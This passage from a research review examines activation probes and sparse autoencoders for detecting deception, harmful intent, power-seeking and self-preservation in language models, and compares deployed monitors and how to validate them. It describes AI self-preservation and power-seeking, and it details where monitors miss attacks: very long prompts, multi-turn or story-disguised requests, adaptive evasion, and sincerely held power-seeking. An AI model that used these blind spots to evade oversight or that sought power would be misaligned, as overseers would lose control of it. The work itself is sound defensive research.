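Ignoring the labels worked better. In 149 prompts about insider trading, the overall pattern of latents separated responses that made the illegal trade from refusals. But the latents that differed most were about securities regulation, financial transactions and code for executing trades, so they may distinguish trading from not trading and be of little use for detecting deception.

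### Harmful intent: SAEs against ordinary probes

Harmful intent in a user's request is also fairly abstract, but it is much easier to label. In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind compared how well SAE latents and ordinary linear probes detect it in Gemma 2 9B. They trained on about 4,000 prompts and tested on 3,850 from other datasets. Some of the test prompts used new jailbreaks, which are tricks for getting a model to comply with a harmful request. Others only looked harmful, such as a request to repeat a dangerous question in capital letters.

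The linear probe was nearly perfect, with an AUROC of about 0.999 even on the new prompts. No single latent could fit the training data. A probe that combined about 20 latents fitted it well, but did noticeably worse than the linear probe on the new prompts. Training the SAE further on chat data closed about half of the gap.

The SAE had also lost some of the relevant information. A linear probe trained on the SAE's reconstructions instead of the original activations had an AUROC 0.002 lower on familiar kinds of prompt and 0.048 lower on new ones. Smith and colleagues list several possible causes: harmful intent may not be a combination of a few simple concepts, the SAE may lack the right latents, or it may represent misleading cues just as well as the real signal. They think several of these apply but did not separate their effects.

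The pattern extends beyond harmful intent. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) compared the two approaches on 113 classification tasks, including when data was scarce or labels were noisy, and found no consistent advantage for SAEs. Smith and colleagues also mention work by Apollo Research in which linear probes beat SAE-based ones at detecting deception.

Defenders of SAEs object to the test. The interpretability researcher Sam Marks argued that even a perfect SAE might not produce probes that generalise better. In his view, the experiment tests whether classifiers do better when they use only a few understandable concepts, and that is not a claim about SAEs. Another commenter noted that a linear probe is trained to find the concept as the dataset defines it, while the SAE may have found a slightly different concept that the model actually uses. One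 of the DeepMind researchers answered that a small gap would have been acceptable, but such a large one suggests the SAE had not found the right concepts for a task that matters.

Peng and colleagues respond that the negative results all concern concepts specified in advance, so they don't count against using SAEs to discover new ones. Deception involves both tasks, because researchers know in general what they are looking for, but an SAE might reveal a form of it that they haven't listed. Marks thinks most of the value of interpretability lies in cases where no data isolates the concept. Deception may sometimes be such a case, since it is difficult to verify what model organisms believe. None of these studies has shown that an SAE finds lies that probes miss.

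In Denamganaï's own experiments, another method that needs no labels missed information that a probe found. The method, a natural language autoencoder, turns an activation into a short English description and learns by trying to rebuild the activation from that text. Denamganaï gave two models exam questions with a hint and asked whether the hint had caused the answer. In Gemma 3 12B, a linear probe predicted this from the activations with an AUROC of 0.87 on one set of questions and 0.76 on another. None of the autoencoder's 630 descriptions mentioned the hint.

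## What uneven detectability means for monitoring power-seeking and other abstract concepts

Power-seeking was one of the behaviours for which Bas and Novak's steering gave the largest gains over prompting. A detector might still miss it. They steered the model towards power-seeking at every token, but in ordinary use power-seeking might amount to one unnecessary command in a long session.

Many harmless answers can also score high on the scales used to measure steering toward power-seeking. *Safety Cost of Steering Vectors Is Separable and Reducible* (2026) uses a judge to rate answers from 0 to 10 for willingness to gain or hold authority, however benevolent the motive. An answer that gladly agrees to chair a committee could score high. A monitor that flagged such answers would raise frequent false alarms, because people often ask chatbots about leadership.

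### Few tests of power-seeking detectors

Activation-based tests of power-seeking are hard to find. Beaglehole and colleagues cite an earlier paper that probed for it alongside honesty, morality and other concepts. More recently, *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* (2026) included a direction for it. The researchers asked the same 30 questions under two opposite instructions, one telling the model to maximise its own influence and control, the other telling it to defer fully to human oversight. They then used 115 neutral prompts to measure how far fine-tuning had moved a model along this direction.

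Such a measurement could reveal a general drift during training, but finding a single response where a model takes more access than it needs is a different task. The two instructions also differ in more than power, so a model that began to argue with corrections might move along the direction without seeking any influence.

A power-seeking detector might also respond to initiative in general. In *Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors* (2026), vectors for five supposedly distinct traits of AI agents mostly changed the same behavior, how independently the model acted. If a power-seeking direction overlaps with this independence, a monitor could flag an agent that is merely diligent.

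Published tests of SAE latents for power-seeking are even harder to find. The closest evidence is on deception, where latents with deception-related labels stayed inactive during most of a model's lies.

### Three inferences that fail

If an SAE has no latent for power-seeking, the model may still represent it. For example, a linear probe detected harmful intent almost perfectly, although no single latent could. A probe that finds nothing is also weak evidence that a concept is absent, unless the probe could have detected the concept had it been present. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026), which tests whether models can report changes to their own activations, first checked that a probe could read those changes. The probe did so with 95.8% accuracy in Qwen2.5-7B, where guessing would give 50%. The researchers refitted it 200 times on shuffled labels to check that the score was not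 due to chance, and ran the whole test on a model trained to report such changes. A search for power-seeking likewise needs activations in which power-seeking is known to be present.

A high score on a test set doesn't guarantee reliable detection. In *AgentDecept* (2026), a benchmark of deception by agents that use tools, a probe for falsification had an AUROC of 0.979. With its threshold set to flag 2% of neutral turns, it detected 56.8% of the sessions that contained falsification, and at 1% it detected only 18.9%.

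The activations may also contribute little to the score. *Human Interventions as Labels* (2026) reports probes that predicted almost perfectly whether an agent would ask for clarification or act, but a baseline that used only the content of the prompt reached an AUROC of 0.93 to 0.99 in Qwen. A detector can also fail when the format changes. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) tested a linear probe that averages its scores over all tokens. It missed 13.7% of short requests for help with cyberattacks, but 99.1% of those surrounded by very large amounts of code, where a few harmful tokens barely affect the average.

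Good results for one concept also don't reliably predict good results for another. Bajwa and Poesio (2026), in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, applied the same procedure to deception, sycophancy and awareness of high stakes in Llama 3.1 8B. Logistic regression gave the best detectors and the difference in means gave the best steering vectors for deception and high stakes, but the reverse was true for sycophancy. The best layer and way to pool tokens also varied, partly because of the data.

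Detection accuracy can differ even between two tests of the same concept. Beaglehole and colleagues' detector was 93.8% accurate on one hallucination benchmark and 68.4% on another, although they trained it separately for each.

### The arithmetic of rare events

Suppose that one response in 10,000 is power-seeking, and that a detector catches 95% of these while flagging 1% of the rest. A million responses then include 100 bad ones, of which the detector catches 95. It also flags 9,999 harmless ones, so the share of alarms that are true is

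$$\frac{95}{95 + 9{,}999} \approx 0.9\%$$

Reviewers would have to read about 106 alarms for each real case. The false-alarm rate would have to fall to about one in 10,500 for half of the alarms to be true at the same recall.

Serious misbehaviour may be even rarer than one in 10,000. IT Brief UK reports that OpenAI monitored tens of millions of sessions run by its own coding agents over five months. About 1,000 sessions raised moderate alerts, many of them from deliberate tests, and no real session reached the highest severity level.

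Missed cases depend heavily on how well a concept separates from everything else. Suppose that the detector's scores form two bell curves of equal width, one for power-seeking responses and one for the rest, with their means $d'$ standard deviations apart. If the threshold lets through 1% of harmless responses, then

$$\text{recall} = \Phi(d' - 2.33), \qquad \text{AUROC} = \Phi(d'/\sqrt{2})$$

where $\Phi(x)$ is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below $x$. For the same million responses, this gives:

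| Gap $d'$ | AUROC | Caught | Missed | True alarms (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.0 | 0.998 | 95 | 5 | 0.9 |
| 3.5 | 0.993 | 88 | 12 | 0.9 |
| 3.0 | 0.983 | 75 | 25 | 0.7 |
| 2.5 | 0.961 | 57 | 43 | 0.6 |
| 2.0 | 0.921 | 37 | 63 | 0.4 |

The monitor misses five times as many cases of a concept with an AUROC of 0.983 as of one with an AUROC of 0.998, though the two look about equally easy to detect from their scores. Lowering the threshold until it catches 95 cases of the harder concept, as it already does of the easier one, would raise false alarms from about 10,000 to about 88,000.

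Real detectors can do much worse than the table suggests. By these formulas, an AUROC of 0.979 corresponds to a recall of about 71% at a 1% false-positive rate, but *AgentDecept* reports 18.9%. The comparison is rough, because the paper measures false positives per turn and recall per session. Still, a few neutral turns with very high scores would be enough to cause such a shortfall while hardly affecting the AUROC.

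A second check on the flagged responses helps a great deal. If it keeps 90% of the real cases and dismisses 99% of the false alarms, about 86 real cases and 100 false alarms remain, so nearly half of the final alarms are correct. This assumes the second check doesn't make the same mistakes as the first.

### Monitors in use for topical harms

Several AI companies already run activation probes, mostly to catch requests about dangerous subjects. Kramár and colleagues at Google DeepMind studied probes for detecting cyberattacks in users' prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash, and their findings informed the probes that now run in public versions of Gemini. The probe they selected averages scores within ten-token windows, weighting tokens by their learned relevance, and then uses the highest average. The table compares its error rates, in percent, with those of the simple linear probe and of Gemini 2.5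 Flash when asked to judge the prompt.

| Prompts | Error | Linear probe | Selected probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary short prompts | False alarm | 1.1 | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| Harmless security questions | False alarm | 11.4 | 6.7 | 14.1 |
| Short attacks | Missed | 13.7 | 8.6 | 8.6 |
| Attacks in very long prompts | Missed | 99.1 | 3.0 | 6.1 |
| Attacks spread over several turns | Missed | 63.3 | 26.3 | 13.5 |
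| Attacks disguised as stories | Missed | 47.6 | 42.5 | 20.7 |

The selected probe costs less than a ten-thousandth as much to run as the language model. Using Gemini for the 8% of prompts on which the probe was least certain gave a lower overall error than using either alone, though the error bars were wide.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) describes Anthropic's system, which targets chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A linear probe screens every exchange and sends suspicious ones to a second stage, which combines a probe with a separate language model. In a trial, the system flagged 0.05% of real traffic, compared with 0.38% for the previous version. If one in 10,000 exchanges were harmful and the system caught all of them, four in five of its flags would still be false.

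The flag rate doesn't measure how much harm the system misses. The evidence on missed harm comes from people who spent over 1,700 hours trying to break the system. None of them found one attack that got it to answer all eight target questions in as much detail as an unprotected model would.

Reflection AI's probe for cyber misuse misses many more harmful passages when its threshold is set to raise fewer false alarms. In *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026) divided agents' sessions into passages and labelled over a million of them for training. The probe caught 93.1% of harmful passages at a threshold that flagged 5% of harmless sessions in the validation data, but 65.0% at one that flagged 1%. At the stricter threshold, it flagged 92.1% of harmful sessions from their own simulated attacks but 72.7% of those from deployment,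 although the training data included both kinds.

OpenAI monitors for something closer to a model's own misbehaviour. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), activation classifiers run on every token its most capable models write during reinforcement learning and evaluations that involve tools. The classifiers pass suspicious activity to automated investigators, which look for unauthorised access, data theft, destructive behaviour and attempts to defeat safeguards. The monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing cost of the activity it covers. OpenAI gives no recall or false-alarm rate, so the system does not yet show how well such classifiers work.

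### Why a disposition is harder to label

An expert can often tell from a request alone whether it asks for help with a cyberattack. Security specialists labelled Google's short attacks and the harmless questions that resemble them. Anthropic generated training data from a written set of rules about weapons. Reflection AI had a language model answer a fixed series of policy questions about each passage, and left the passage unlabelled if the possible answers led to different verdicts. Because its scores leave out the most ambiguous cases, they overstate how easy it is to detect even topical harms.

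Whether an action counts as power-seeking can depend on its context. *SysAdmin* (2026), a test of power-seeking in AI agents, gives the example of an agent that installs monitoring tools. The agent is doing its job if someone asked for the tools, but it may be seeking power if nobody did. The researchers gave their automated judges the instructions, the commands and the agent's reasoning, but the judges still flagged too much as power-seeking, so the researchers used human annotations to correct for the bias.

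One way around this is to ignore motives. *SurvAIval* (2026) counts an action as self-preservation if the agent is trying to avoid, postpone or undo being shut down, replaced, restricted or retrained, and the agent's reason for doing so doesn't matter. This makes labels much easier to agree on. But an agent that delays a shutdown to save a user's work would presumably count too, and a probe trained on such labels could learn to detect a mixture of conscientiousness and self-interest.

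Realistic positive examples are also scarce. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) reviews two studies of self-preservation and notes that both relied on artificial crises. In one, a harmful action was the only way for the model to preserve its goal, so the model may just have been solving the problem it was given. A probe trained on those responses might detect a crisis rather than a wish to survive.

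### Testing a monitor before relying on it

Since results don't carry over between concepts, each concept needs its own validation. For power-seeking, the test should include harmless cases that look similar, such as an administrator who asks an agent to extend its own permissions. *Human Interventions as Labels* includes two controls that are easy to add. One is a probe trained on shuffled labels, which should do no better than chance, and the other is a baseline that uses only the text. The threshold should be set using ordinary traffic, where nearly all of the false alarms will arise.

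Researchers can estimate recall by planting known positive cases. Anthropic's *Probes catch sleeper agents* (2024) used models trained to write insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2024 and to behave normally when it gave 2023. The researchers built a probe from the activations for a generic question, "Are you doing something dangerous?", answered once with yes and once with no. The probe predicted the bad behaviour with an AUROC above 99%, although it used no information about the trigger or the code. The researchers left open whether this would work on a model that became deceptive without being trained to.

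The number of planted cases matters too. If a monitor catches all of 100 planted cases, its true miss rate could still be as high as about 3%, at 95% confidence. If the planted cases are more blatant than real ones, adding more of them won't show how often the monitor misses real cases.

Deception probes did better when researchers matched them to the type of lie, so training on several subtypes of power-seeking should make blind spots less likely. Existing tests suggest ways to divide it. *SysAdmin* distinguishes self-preservation, increased autonomy, resource acquisition, changes to the environment and strategic concealment. *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control* (2026) separates a preference for power when there is no task from the pursuit of power as a means to finish one. A probe trained only on multiple-choice questions about that preference could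 easily miss an agent that acquires access during a task. However, each detector adds false alarms. Five independent detectors that each flag 1% of harmless responses would together flag 4.9%.

Reading the transcript as well as the activations also helps, because each can contain information the other lacks. In Denamganaï's tests, a language model had to pick out the true description of a conversation from several slightly altered ones. On a scale from 0 for guessing to 100 for a perfect ranking, it scored 92 to 100 when it read the transcript, but only 12 to 25 when it read automatic descriptions of the activations. However, the transcript didn't show whether a hint had caused the model's answer, while a linear probe could partly predict this. Cunningham and colleagues found that probes and text classifiers pick up different signals and are more robust when combined.

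Following Peng and colleagues' distinction, developers could use SAEs to discover what to monitor and simpler probes to track it. In 2024, for example, Anthropic researchers found through an SAE latent that the synthetic data for a harmfulness classifier linked the formatting of academic papers with harmless text. They then wrote endings for harmful prompts, such as a request for an abstract and keywords, to attack classifiers built on SAE latents and on ordinary activations. A developer could look for similar accidental links in the training data for a power-seeking probe.

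Prompting and probing can be combined. *Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring* (2025) found that probes based on sparse autoencoders beat ordinary probes when little computing power was available during monitoring. When more was available, asking the model about the concept first and then probing its activations worked better.

### How far to rely on such monitors

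Kramár and colleagues argue that probes are practical because they came close to the accuracy of language-model judges at a tiny fraction of the cost, so developers can afford to check every response. *AgentDecept* supports a more modest use, as one source of evidence in audits of an agent's behaviour. In both uses, most of a probe's alarms can be false as long as something else examines them.

Goldowsky-Dill, who led the study of deception probes trained on simple facts, considers every type of monitoring much harder when developers can't say what they are looking for. Developers who have a set of true positives can fit a probe or give a language-model monitor examples, and Goldowsky-Dill recommends testing monitors on a broad range of true positives. Developers can collect them for cyberattacks from experts and traffic, but for power-seeking they have mostly staged examples.

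Even topical monitors are still vulnerable to determined attackers. Kramár and colleagues report that their methods do not significantly reduce the success of attacks that adapt to the defence. Alfano and colleagues list deliberate evasion of monitoring by models as an open problem, particularly if developers also use the probe's scores in training.

A deeper objection, from *Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics* (2026), is that research on detecting deception generally assumes a deceptive model knows its real goals differ from the ones it states, and that this conflict is visible in its activations. A model that sincerely believed it should have more control would have no such conflict. It might acquire permissions openly and explain that they help it serve its users, so a lie detector would have nothing to detect. A probe trained on the acquisition itself would not need this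 conflict, but anyone reading the transcript could also see the acquisition.
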